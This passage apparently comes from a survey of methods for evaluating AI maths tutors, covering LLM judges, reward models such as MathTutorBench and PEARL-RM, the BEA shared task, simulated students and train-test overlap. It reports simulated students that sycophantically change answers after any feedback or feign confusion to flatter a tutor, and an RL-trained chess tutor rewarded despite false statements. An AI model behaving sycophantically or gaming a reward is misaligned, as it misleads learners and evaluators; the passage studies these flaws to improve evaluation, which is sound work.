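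*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a more recent study, had more encouraging results. It compared an LLM judge with eight people with an average of almost three years' maths tutoring experience. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the replies in the same order, was 0.71 for overall quality. The judge agreed with the tutors much more closely on how caring a reply was (0.79) than on how useful it was (0.54) or how human it sounded (0.53).

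*EduFair-Bench* (2026) gives an example of a judging error. In a chemistry dialogue, the tutor asked the student to recall a reason and then supplied it in the same turn. The human labeller gave no credit for scaffolding or for leaving the student something to do. The judge gave credit for both, and its explanation was that the reply contained a "Can you recall why?" question.

A model judge's verdict can also depend on which reply comes first. *PATS* ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Its three judges agreed with one another (kappa of 0.35 to 0.41) more than the educators recruited online did. Higher agreement may not mean more accurate verdicts, because models with similar training can share the same mistakes.

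### How the MathTutorBench reward model works

Macina and colleagues trained a reward model to score the teaching tasks in MathTutorBench. They based it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is small enough to run on thousands of replies with little compute. The training has three steps.

1. Count how many desired criteria each reply meets. Call this number f.
2. Pair up replies to the same conversation. The reply with the higher f is "chosen", the other is "rejected", and the margin is the difference between their counts.
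3. Train the model to give each reply a score r, so that the chosen reply scores higher than the rejected one. For each pair,

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − margin),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by pushing the two scores apart.

Suppose the training data included SocraticLM's and the human teacher's replies about the croissants. SocraticLM's reply never says outright that there is a mistake, so a labeller might credit it with seven of the eight MRBench criteria. The teacher's reply leaves only 8 × 4 to work out. It might get four, for withholding the final answer, giving some help, making the next step clear and sounding human. The margin is 7 − 4 = 3.

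If the model scores the chosen reply 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5 early in training, the order is right but the gap is much smaller than the margin of 3. The sigmoid of 1.0 − 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 is 0.076, which gives a loss of 2.58. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.47. The finished model gave these replies 7.66 and −1.91. With the same margin, the sigmoid of 6.57 is 0.999 and the loss is about 0.001, so further training on this pair would hardly change the model.

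The margin made little difference to accuracy. When Macina and colleagues added it to a model trained on MRBench alone, the average gap between scores grew from 2.60 to 7.68, but accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The win rate depends only on which reply scores higher, so wider gaps do not improve it.

The pairs matter more. MRBench supplied 4,521 of the 5,856 pairs its dialogues allow, so roughly a quarter were probably ties, which the method leaves out. The model gets no training on pairs of replies with equal counts but different strengths, like the two about the five-sided shape. MathDial supplied another 3,615 pairs, in which the chosen reply is a teacher's turn that probes the student's thinking or focuses it on a step, and the rejected reply is the reference solution. These pairs teach the model to prefer a probing question to a worked solution, whatever the student has just said.

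The scores Macina and colleagues publish for the croissant conversation show the likely effect. The four replies that ask the student a question all score above 4.5, and the other five all score below zero. LearnLM's question is about why the student multiplied 24 by 2, but that step was correct. The student's mistake was to double the 48 sandwiches afterwards. The paper nevertheless describes the question as aimed at the exact error, and the scoring model gave it 7.47, almost as much as SocraticLM's question about the real mistake. One conversation can't establish a general fault, but it suggests that the score depends more on whether a reply asks a question than on whether the question addresses the student's mistake.

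### The test on expert and novice replies

Macina and colleagues validated the model on 482 of Bridge's pairs of novice and expert replies. A scorer is right when it gives the expert's reply the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

The final model, trained on both MRBench and MathDial, was right on 84% of 482 pairs, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. Training on MathDial alone gave 77%. Training only on synthetic dialogues, which another model had generated from GSM8K solutions and matching sub-questions, gave 60%. The prompted LLM judges (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Prometheus 2) scored below 70% even with detailed guidelines, and general-purpose reward models did only slightly better than chance. Macina and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each of six criteria, and adding up the classifiers' results gave 66%.

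Synthetic pairs are not always this weak. Petukhova and Kochmar used a language model to improve or worsen existing replies in one respect at a time, such as clarity or scaffolding. A reward model with only half a billion parameters, trained on these pairs alone, matched human judgments in 69% of comparisons. Adding MRBench pairs ranked by their weighted scores raised this to 74%. These results are not directly comparable with those of the MathTutorBench reward model, which was evaluated on a different test.

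They argue that the Bridge test may overestimate the MathTutorBench model, because the novices' replies are often generic phrases such as "try again". A scorer can rank experts' replies above these without much ability to judge teaching, and length alone might even be enough. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) found that novices' replies in the related shared-task data were markedly shorter than experts', but that length had no detectable link with human quality ratings after accounting for other features of a reply. A rule that always picks the longer reply would therefore be a useful baseline for the Bridge test.

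The test is also close to the training data. Its 482 pairs share no problems or dialogues with that data, but 60 of the 192 MRBench dialogues used in training also come from Bridge, so the model had trained on replies from the same source, including novice ones. The 84% score is good evidence that the model can tell experts from novices on this platform. The test does not cover the harder task of comparing two fluent language models, which developers mostly want to do.

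Researchers still use the MathTutorBench model. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors by reinforcement learning, cuts real dialogues at the middle teacher turn and uses the model to score the tutor's next reply, the kind of text it was built for. The study also collects separate judge ratings of teaching quality and factual correctness, which the model could miss because of its preference for questions.

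### The PEARL test on whole dialogues

Chang and colleagues built a reward model, PEARL-RM, to train their tutor. To find out whether it agreed with teachers, they tested it alongside other scorers on a sample of 300 pairs of whole dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair covered the same problem with the same simulated student. Two experienced teachers compared every pair independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the same dialogue as the teachers. The last three columns group the pairs by how far apart Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored the two dialogues. The group sizes are calculated from the percentages.

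| Scorer | All 300 pairs | Large gap (123) | Medium gap (102) | Small gap (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL-RM | 82.0% | 94.3% | 76.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 89.4% | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| MathTutorBench reward model | 50.7% | 50.4% | 54.9% | 45.3% |

The 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n pairs is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the MathTutorBench model, this is 1.96 × √(0.507 × 0.493/300), or 5.7 points, so its true agreement is probably between 45% and 56%, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing. For PEARL-RM, the margin is 4.3 points, giving a range from 78% to 86%. The gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. PEARL-RM's lead over GPT-5.1 is 11 pairs out of 300, which could easily be due to chance.

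In the large-gap column, the MathTutorBench model was right on only 62 of 123 pairs, about the same as guessing. A merely imprecise scorer would still do better on these obvious cases than on close ones, so the model's scores in these dialogues were unrelated to the teachers' preferences.

One explanation is that the scorer was itself out of distribution. It was trained on single replies to dialogues that averaged three or four turns, while the PEARL dialogues could run to 20. Chang and colleagues do not say how they applied the scorer to these longer dialogues. They could have averaged the scores of all the tutor's turns, scored only the last turn, or treated the whole dialogue as one long reply, and each choice could give a different winner. Scoring only the last turn would be especially unfair, because a good tutor may end by summarizing the solution, and the scorer was trained to rate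 solutions below questions.

Other scorers have failed in a similar way outside mathematics. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied automatic replies to questions on university course forums in 40 departments, from criminal law to transportation systems. Two graduate students in education rated the replies on a five-level rubric with good agreement. Classifiers built from their ratings were reliable for the simpler teaching skills on replies like those in the training set. They generalised poorly to other replies, even for the simplest skill, clearing up a misunderstanding.

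The other explanation is that the team behind a competing scorer, PEARL-RM, ran the comparison. They chose the dialogues, the instructions to the teachers and the way to apply each model, and they had little reason to find the best way to use other teams' models. They had also trained PEARL-RM on whole dialogues scored with Gemini 3 Pro, and they used another Gemini model to determine which pairs counted as easy. That probably makes the rise from small to large gaps look steeper for scorers whose scores resemble Gemini's.

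But bias alone is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5.1 had no connection with PEARL and agreed with the teachers almost as often as PEARL-RM did, so the teachers' preferences were not peculiar to one rubric. The two explanations could also both be true, since a rival's test can be unfair because it uses a scorer on the wrong kind of text. The test is a strong reason not to use the MathTutorBench model on whole dialogues without a new check, but it is weak evidence about win rates on single replies. To settle that question, an independent group would have to ask teachers to compare single replies from current tutor models and then run both scorers on them.

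### Predicting labels for each criterion

A single quality score does not show what was wrong with a reply. In 2025, BEA, a workshop on educational language technology, ran a public competition, or shared task, to predict the human labels, with a separate track for each of four MRBench criteria. More than 50 teams took part. They developed their systems on 2,476 labelled replies, and the organisers tested them on 1,547 replies to new dialogues (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*).

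The main measure was macro F1. F1 combines how many of a label's cases a system finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. Macro F1 averages this over the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In the mistake identification track, a system that always answered "yes" would be right 74% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.28. The lenient version merges "to some extent" with "yes".

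| Track | Always the commonest label | Best team, three labels | Best team, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistake location | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Providing guidance | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Actionability | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The systems could tell good replies from bad ones fairly well, but had trouble with partly good ones. Guidance was the hardest to judge, probably because help can take so many forms. The teams' predictions were wrong for 37% of replies by human experts, compared with 20% of GPT-4's replies. Any benchmark that compares a model with human teachers may therefore score the human replies less reliably.

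In a fifth track, teams had to identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply, and the best system reached a macro F1 of 0.97. The task was easier because each tutor wrote at most one reply per dialogue. Still, the result suggests a possible shortcut in the other tracks, since the same seven language models wrote replies for both the development and test sets. A system that recognised GPT-4's style could predict "yes" for mistake identification and usually be right without assessing the reply. Nobody has shown that the winning systems did this, but they have had no exposure to a newly trained tutor's style, so their scores may not hold for that tutor.

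Later work has improved on some of these results, though not on the same test. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on part of the competition's development data and tested them on the rest. One model reached 0.77 for mistake identification, and another matched an earlier system's 0.69 for actionability. An earlier system using Gemini 2.5 Pro remained ahead on the other two criteria, location (0.68) and guidance (0.67). When they trained one model with its reasoning mode on, its score for mistake identification fell from 0.72 to 0.22 because it solved the students' maths problems instead of giving labels.

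### FATE

FATE is a set of four scorers, one for each track, built from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) first trained the scorers on the competition's 300 development dialogues. They then used distillation, in which a larger model produces training data for a smaller one. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,350 new conversations, each with three good, three average and three poor tutor replies. This gave 12,150 labelled replies and a better balance between good and bad examples.

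Lenient F1 rose on all four criteria, from 0.84 to 0.96 for mistake identification and from 0.70 to 0.91 for location. The gains were smaller when all three labels were scored, and the score for actionability fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Lenient accuracy for guidance also fell, from 82% to 78%. The abstract gives a largest gain of 22.63 points, but the largest F1 gain in the paper's results is 20.42.

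The extra data made the scorer more generous in doubtful cases. For mistake identification, it labelled half of the "to some extent" replies "yes" before distillation and 65% afterwards. Lenient scoring treats the two labels as one, so it does not count this error at all. The paper also does not describe the test data. If the data included some of Claude's conversations, part of the gain would come from learning how Claude writes deliberately good or bad replies, which is easier than judging real ones.

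Al Hannan and colleagues then used FATE to rank commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 82.9%, followed by ChatGPT 5.5 Instant (80.8%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (80.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.0%). Gemini scored 100% for mistake identification, but this is less impressive because the scorer turns most doubtful cases into "yes". No teacher checked these ratings. The gaps between the top three are small, and individual scores come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests only about 200 replies per model. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which replies deserve a closer look, but weak evidence that one of the top three teaches better than another.

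### What to report about a scorer

Developers should report a scorer's agreement with teachers for each dimension as well as overall, since a scorer can be good at judging tone and poor at judging usefulness. Next to each figure, they should give the agreement between teachers and the result of always choosing the most common label. An agreement of 75% is impressive if teachers agree with one another 80% of the time, but if 75% of the replies have the same label, a scorer could match it by choosing that label every time.

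Evaluations should also report agreement by pair difficulty. Teachers' judgments should determine the difficulty, for example through how often they disagree on a pair, because a grouping made by another language model favours scorers that resemble that model. At 80% agreement, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 250 pairs per difficulty level, or about 750 for three levels.

The pairs should match the text the scorer will judge in subject, length and format, and at least some should come from the tutor model under test and its base model. Otherwise the scorer's errors may all favour one side. Suppose teachers compare the two models on 100 items and prefer each model on 50, and the scorer agrees with the teachers on 80 of the items. If the scorer gives extra credit for questions, and training has taught the tutor model to ask more of them, all 20 errors could go in the tutor model's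 favour. Its win rate would then be 70%, even though the teachers consider it no better than its base model.

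## Testing with simulated students

Testing a tutor over a whole conversation requires someone to play the student. Real pupils take time and money to recruit, and a pupil who has learned a topic from one tutor can't start again from the same point with another. A language model playing the student can restart from the same point with each tutor and repeat the lesson hundreds of times. Adak and colleagues found simulated students in 14 of the 88 tutoring studies they coded.

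### One cycle: test, teach, test again

The simplest measure of a lesson is the gain, which is the simulated student's score on a test after the lesson minus its score on the same test before. *TeachBench* measures this with 1,089 questions in seven subjects from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

1. A language model labels each question with the points of the exam syllabus it involves, such as the definition of a function.
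2. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, answers the question without help.
3. The teacher model receives the syllabus points but never sees the question. It explains each point, checks the student's understanding and decides when to stop, within a limit of 30 turns.
4. The student answers the question again, with the lesson still in its context.

Hiding the question stops the teacher from passing on the answer. It also makes the second test harder than retrying the problem from the lesson. The researchers ran three lessons per teacher and collected 64 answers after each one, so a lucky guess has little effect on the score.

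In maths, the student answered 60.5% of questions correctly before any teaching and 68.2% after lessons from the best teacher, Qwen3-235B, a gain of 7.6 points. But the student's own prompt lists the syllabus points, and that list alone raised the score to 64.9%, so the lesson itself added only 3.3 points. All twelve teachers, including a copy of the student, finished within 1.6 points of one another, which is less than three of the 166 maths questions.

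The student also had little left to learn. Before any teaching, it got 97.6% of the maths questions right at least once when given 64 attempts at each, and the lessons hardly changed that figure. The teaching made the student more consistent on problems it could already solve, which is different from teaching a pupil something they don't know.

The table gives the results for GPT-5 as the teacher. The changes come from the unrounded scores.

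| Subject | Untaught | With the topic list | After the lesson | Change from untaught | Change from topic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% | +7.1 | +2.7 |
| History | 77.4% | 80.3% | 82.3% | +4.9 | +2.0 |
| Politics | 78.7% | 80.8% | 82.0% | +3.2 | +1.1 |
| Biology | 78.3% | 76.5% | 77.7% | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| Geography | 80.3% | 77.8% | 77.8% | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Physics | 71.9% | 66.7% | 68.9% | −3.1 | +2.1 |
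| Chemistry | 72.2% | 67.0% | 66.5% | −5.7 | −0.5 |

Much of the difference between subjects seems to come from how this particular student model reacts to a list of topics, so it is weak evidence about the teaching. Compared with the untaught scores, the lessons seem to do harm in four subjects, which the researchers attribute to the complicated scenarios in physics and chemistry questions. But the physics score had already fallen by 5.2 points when the student received the topic list, before any teaching. GPT-5's lesson then raised it by 2.1 points, more than in politics. The other two teachers did less well in physics (+1.1 and −0.5).

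The ranking of teachers also changed between subjects. Qwen3-235B, the best of the three teachers in maths, came last in each of the other six subjects, though by small margins.

Giving the teachers example problems made their maths lessons less effective. GPT-5's gain fell from 7.1 points to 4.1, and Claude 4 Opus's from 7.1 to 2.7. Both were below the 4.4 points from the topic list alone. The transcripts suggest that the teachers spent the lesson correcting the student's answers to the examples and explained less of the topic. The study had no human pupils or teachers, so it can't show whether people would also learn less this way.

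### How researchers build a simulated student

Most simulated students are general models prompted to play a student, sometimes with an assigned personality, ability level or misconception. This takes few resources, but the model already has knowledge that the student is supposed to lack. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the "competence paradox". According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), the student's level then depends on the model's own ability, different learners become much alike, and the errors real students make rarely appear. The paper proposes having the model predict what a given learner will do next, so that it no longer has to act as if it lacked that knowledge.

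Another method is to fine-tune a model on what real students wrote or did. One student rarely produces enough records for this, so *StudentSim* trains in two stages. For chess, the researchers first trained a model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then made a copy for each of 30 players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records.

Chang and colleagues gave their simulated student an explicit knowledge state. Their system splits a problem into units of knowledge, works out which units depend on which, and records the ones the student has mastered. It also gives the student five traits, including perseverance and attention. At each turn, it chooses an action for the student, such as attempting a step or asking for help, writes a matching reply, and updates the record. The developer can therefore set knowledge and personality separately. But a general model still writes the reply,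 and the record does not remove that model's other knowledge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to remove such knowledge by training a model to lose specific concepts so that a tutor can teach them again.

A more detailed student is not necessarily a more realistic one, as Adak and colleagues point out. They recommend checking three properties:

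- **Behaviour:** the student makes the same kinds of mistakes and replies as real students.
- **Ability:** it succeeds about as often as a real student at the level it represents.
- **Reaction to teaching:** it responds to different tutoring moves as a real student would.

When comparing tutors, it matters most that a simulated student reacts to teaching as a real student would. This is also the hardest thing to check, because the record of a real lesson shows only how the student reacted to what the tutor actually said.

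### Simulated replies compared with real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* tests how closely simulated students match real ones in behaviour, and to some extent in ability, using chats between middle-school pupils and trained human tutors on Eedi, an online maths platform. The researchers trained their own simulators on part of the data and tested every method on 382 other dialogues. At each student turn, the simulator received the real conversation up to that point and generated the next message, which the researchers compared with what the pupil had written.

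| Simulator | Same type of move | Same correctness | Same error | Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the same dialogue | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real dialogues | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.74 |

The small trained model best matched the pupils' meaning and type of move (such as answering, asking or acknowledging). The prompted models scored slightly higher on correctness, but only because they nearly always answered correctly and most of the pupils' answers were also correct. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring maths checked 190 turns and found much the same pattern.

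Students simulated by prompting also wrote too much. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 even with an example dialogue to copy. When a tutor left one pupil to enter an answer, the pupil typed "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that included thanks and the letter of the answer. The trained model wrote too little, averaging 2.3 words per message, and used much the same style for every pupil.

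The low scores for reproducing errors are a less serious flaw than they seem. Two real pupils might make different mistakes after the same conversation, so even a perfect simulator would often fail to match a particular pupil's error. For testing a tutor, a realistic mix of errors matters more than reproducing one child's mistake. But the prompted students also get the mix wrong, because they answer correctly too often.

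Each prediction starts from a real conversation, so the study can't show how far a simulator drifts after ten turns of its own replies. The study also covers only maths.

### Can experts spot the simulated student?

Chang and colleagues ran a blinded test of whether human experts could tell their simulated student from real pupils. They cut 1,000 Eedi conversations just before a pupil's message and had the simulator write a reply. The experts then saw the real and simulated replies in random order and tried to identify the real one. They were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the simulated students built for MathDial and SocraticLM, the figures were 63.3% and 65.3%.

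If the experts judged each pair once, the margin of error is about 3 points. The experts could therefore tell real from simulated replies, though not reliably. The differences between the three simulators could be due to chance, so the test gives little evidence that an explicit knowledge state makes replies more realistic.

A similar test in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) had a better result. Experts chose among a real student's reply, a simulated one and one from an older system. They picked the real reply 42.1% of the time and the simulated one 41.7%, which suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart.

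Both tests evaluate single replies. A simulator can write a convincing message and still behave oddly over a lesson, for example by understanding everything at turn 3 and nothing at turn 5. Chang and colleagues did assess the realism of whole dialogues. Their simulator scored 4.46 out of 5, against 3.88 and 3.49 for the other two simulators, but the only rater was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model judged the answers in their test of ability, where simulated students with a higher ability setting answered more accurately. This shows that the setting works, but a "low-ability" simulated student could still be much stronger than a real one.

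### Reactions to relevant and irrelevant feedback

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested how simulated students react to teaching. They took wrong answers that come from a known misconception and gave the simulated student one of three kinds of feedback. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately. Targeted feedback explains that the fractions need a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, perhaps one about multiplication. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. A realistic student should usually correct the answer after targeted feedback and seldom after the other two. The researchers measure this with

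selective flip score = T − (M + G)/2,

where T, M and G are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that only targeted feedback works, and 0 means that the content of the feedback makes no difference.

On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself in 91% of cases after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B's rates were 94%, 93% and 92%, for a score of 0.01. The pattern held across seven models, and a prompt that asked the student to consider whether the feedback was relevant did not fix it. The models seem to treat any sign of an error as a cue to solve the problem again.

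The prompt in this test included the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer the misconception. A simulator might stick to a misconception better if the prompt stated it. Fine-tuning on examples of selective behaviour raised the score by up to 0.56.

A simulated student that corrects its answer whatever the tutor asks can't distinguish good tutors from bad ones. In the croissant problem, one tutor asks how many croissants each sandwich needs, which addresses the student's mistake, and another asks about a step the student got right. If the student changes its answer from $64 to $32 in both cases, both tutors get full marks.

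### The chess experiment

*StudentSim* scores its simulators on two abilities, and trained simulators beat GPT-5.4 on both in chess, English writing and maths. In chess, the first ability is predicting a particular player's next move. The trained simulators were right 51.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for Maia2, a model built to predict human moves, and 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when prompted with the player's history. The second is switching from a bad move to the recommended one after reading a tutor's advice, which the trained simulators did 91% of the time and GPT-5.4 did 72% of the time.

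The second measure would be highest for a student who always follows good advice. Real players don't, so a high score is not evidence of realism. A language model wrote the chess advice for the study, so there is no record of how the players would have responded to it. The measure also doesn't test whether bad advice fails, the weakness that Do and colleagues found.

The researchers then used simulators to train a chess tutor. In each round, the tutor model saw a position and a bad move that a real player had made there, and wrote advice. The simulated player read the advice and chose again. A chess engine measured how much better the new move was, and that improvement became the reward. One tutor trained with StudentSim as the player and another with GPT-5.4, while a third had no reinforcement learning. All three started from the same fine-tuned model. Eight competitive players rated the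 tutors, giving each one 74 ratings in total.

| Tutor | Advice with no misleading factual error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 was accurate in 53 of 74 ratings, compared with 56 for the tutor without reinforcement learning. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that training improved accuracy. This can happen because the reward depends on the player's new move, not on whether the advice is true. The tutor still earns the reward if the simulated player finds a better move despite a false statement about the board.

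The StudentSim tutor did much better, with 67 accurate ratings, but its reward had two extra parts, one penalising advice that misdescribed the board and one rewarding the intended teaching style. These parts correspond closely to accuracy and personalisation, where the tutor gained most. Its lead over the GPT-5.4 tutor was only 0.23 points on guidance, which neither part targets directly.

The researchers argue that the extra parts belong to the simulator because they use its internal representations, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But a developer could add a separate check for false statements about the board to any reward. The experiment shows that the simulator and the extra parts together produce a better-rated tutor, but not how much of the improvement comes from the more realistic student. Measuring that would require training a tutor with StudentSim's moves alone.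 The raters also judged only the advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether it improves anyone's chess.

### How a simulated student flatters a tutor

A simulated student can say it is lost even though the model behind it can solve the problem. It then recovers as soon as the tutor says something helpful, and the tutor gets the credit. Behaviour counts from Chang and colleagues suggest this may happen. Their simulated students expressed uncertainty or confusion in 47.6% of turns but made a plainly wrong attempt in only 4.5%. For the MathDial student, the figures were 51.8% and 3.2%. These counts aren't proof, because some real students also hesitate and then get the answer right. A tester can check by pausing the lesson when the student says it is confused and having it attempt the problem several times. If it usually succeeds, it could already solve the problem without further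 help.

A simulated student can also use knowledge it was supposed to lack. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this competence leakage in its study of 3,339 messages written by simulated young learners in conversations with human teachers. Even a factually correct reply is a failure of this kind if the child it represents would not have known the answer. Leakage raises every tutor's success rate, and weak tutors benefit most because their students would otherwise have stayed stuck.

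The best protection is a control lesson with a tutor that only says the answer is wrong and asks the student to try again. Suppose the student's score rises from 40% to 70% with the tutor model and from 40% to 62% in the control lesson. Only 8 of the 30 points gained with the tutor model depend on anything particular to it. The results of Do and colleagues suggest that the control gain could be large.

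The third problem arises when the student and the judge are the same model or close relatives. The judge may rate the student's unrealistic replies as realistic, and a tutor trained this way can learn phrasing that works on that model family but not on people. The same risk applies when the student and tutor share a model. Chang and colleagues built both the student and the tutor from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used Gemini models to label the training data for their reward model, score the finished tutor and rate the simulated student's realism.

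The checks with two other simulated students are inconclusive because those students were also language models playing a role, and all three may be too easy to teach. Using human judges doesn't remove this problem, because the teachers in the blind comparisons were also reading conversations with simulated students.

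## Choosing what to hold out and checking for overlap

A benchmark can be out of distribution for one tutor and very close to the training data of another. MathTutorBench would be new to a tutor trained on chess advice, but a tutor trained on MathDial conversations would already have seen problems and student mistakes from the same source, and replies by the same teachers. A developer therefore has to compare each test with what the particular tutor was trained on.

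### How to compare a test with a tutor's training

1. List what went into the tutor's training: the problems, the dialogues, any simulated student and any reward model or judge. Include the language models that wrote or labelled this material.
2. Make the same list for the test.
3. Trace each entry on both lists to its original source, since datasets with different names often share one.
4. Compare the lists one respect at a time (problems, subject, learner and so on), and mark each respect as same, related or new.
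5. Search for individual problems that appear on both sides, including reworded ones.
6. Claim only what the new respects support.

Checking for shared problems matters even when the developer has split one dataset at random. *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) put 80% of its conversations in a training set and the rest in a test set. Some problems had several conversations, so about 60% of the problems in the test set also appeared in the training set. The paper reported results separately for problems that did and did not appear in the training set, using BLEU to measure how closely each model's replies matched the teachers' wording.

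| Model | Trained on MathDial? | BLEU, problems seen in training | BLEU, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 780M | Yes | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| T5 780M | Yes | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| OPT 1.3B | Yes | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | No | 2.1 | 2.3 |

All nine trained models scored lower on new problems, by 23% to 41%. ChatGPT did not, which suggests that the new problems weren't simply harder, but its scores are so low that a moderate difference might not show. Word overlap is also a poor measure of tutoring. Still, Flan-T5's score of 9.7 on the whole test set would have hidden a large drop. To avoid this, developers should keep all conversations about the same problem on one side of the split.

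### What each held-out respect supports

| Respect | Example of a new test | What it would show if the gain holds |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Problems from an unrelated collection | The gain does not depend on particular problems |
| Subject | Chemistry, after training in maths | The gain extends to chemistry |
| Language | The same items in Spanish | The gain extends to lessons in Spanish |
| Learner | Real pupils, or students simulated by an unrelated model | The gain does not depend on the habits of the training student |
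| Dialogue length | The twentieth turn, after training on the first four | The gain lasts into a longer lesson |
| Reply format | A whole conversation, after training on single replies | The tutor can build on its own earlier replies |
| Scorer | Teachers, or a judge with no link to the training | The gain is more than one scorer's preference |
| Teaching principles | Items that call for an explanation, after training that rewarded questions | The tutor can do more than one kind of teaching |

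Each claim covers only what the developer tested. A gain that holds in chemistry is some reason to expect one in physics, but little reason to expect one in history. Some features of a test are also hard to change on their own. If the items are translated into Spanish, for instance, a drop in the score could come from the scorer unless it works as well in Spanish as in the original language.

Dialogue length is easy to overlook, but it can change how tutors compare. In the MathDial study, the tutor models taught the same simulated student that the study's teachers had talked to. The student reached the right answer within five turns in 30% of conversations with the trained Flan-T5 tutor and 29% with ChatGPT. Within ten turns, the figures were 39% and 53%. A five-turn test would have shown almost no difference between them. ChatGPT's later lead isn't clear evidence of better teaching, because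 by then it had told the student the answer in 32% of conversations, compared with 4% for the trained tutor.

Two benchmarks can cover the same school maths but apply different teaching principles. Each item in KMP-Bench (Shi and colleagues) tells the tutor which kind of teaching to use. In one, the student has just understood why a word problem becomes x/6 + 7 = 19, and the tutor has to demonstrate the solution. DeepSeek-V3 instead asked whether the student would like to try solving it together, and its reply lost to the reference. The researchers found this fault, a vague question in place of the requested teaching, in 23.4% of the 676 DeepSeek replies that lost. The MathTutorBench scorer tends to give questions higher scores, so it might well have scored such a reply above the reference. A tutor that improves on both benchmarks has probably learned more than a habit of asking questions.

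Changing one aspect of the test at a time shows what a gain depends on. Changing several at once is closer to real use, but if the gain disappears, the developer can't tell why. It makes sense to do both, starting with the single changes.

### The shared ancestry of the common datasets

Much of the research on maths tutoring relies on a small family of datasets. Most of them go back to GSM8K.

| Dataset | Source material | What its builders added | Use in MathTutorBench |
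|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | Worked solutions | Problem solving and Socratic questioning |
| MathDial | GSM8K problems | Wrong solutions from ChatGPT, and 2,861 conversations between teachers and a simulated student | Scaffolding and instruction-following items; training the scorer |
| StepVerify | 1,002 wrong solutions from MathDial | Teachers' marks on the first wrong step | All three tasks on understanding the student |
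| Bridge | Online lessons with real pupils | Experts' revisions of novice replies | Scaffolding and instruction-following items; testing the scorer |
| MRBench | 132 dialogues from MathDial and 60 from Bridge | Replies from seven models, with human labels | Training the scorer |

New datasets are still being built from MathDial. *Intent Matters* (2025), for example, adds more detailed labels for the teachers' intentions. A developer who trains on those labels and tests on StepVerify is using datasets built from the same conversations, despite their different names.

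Some of the data also comes from language models. The MathDial researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem from ChatGPT and used the most common wrong answer as the student's mistake. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) then asked teachers to mark the first wrong step in these solutions. The teachers' marks are reliable, with a kappa of 0.75 on the tenth of the data that a second person checked. But because ChatGPT made the mistakes, a tutor that gets better at finding them may not improve as much with children's mistakes, which can be messier.

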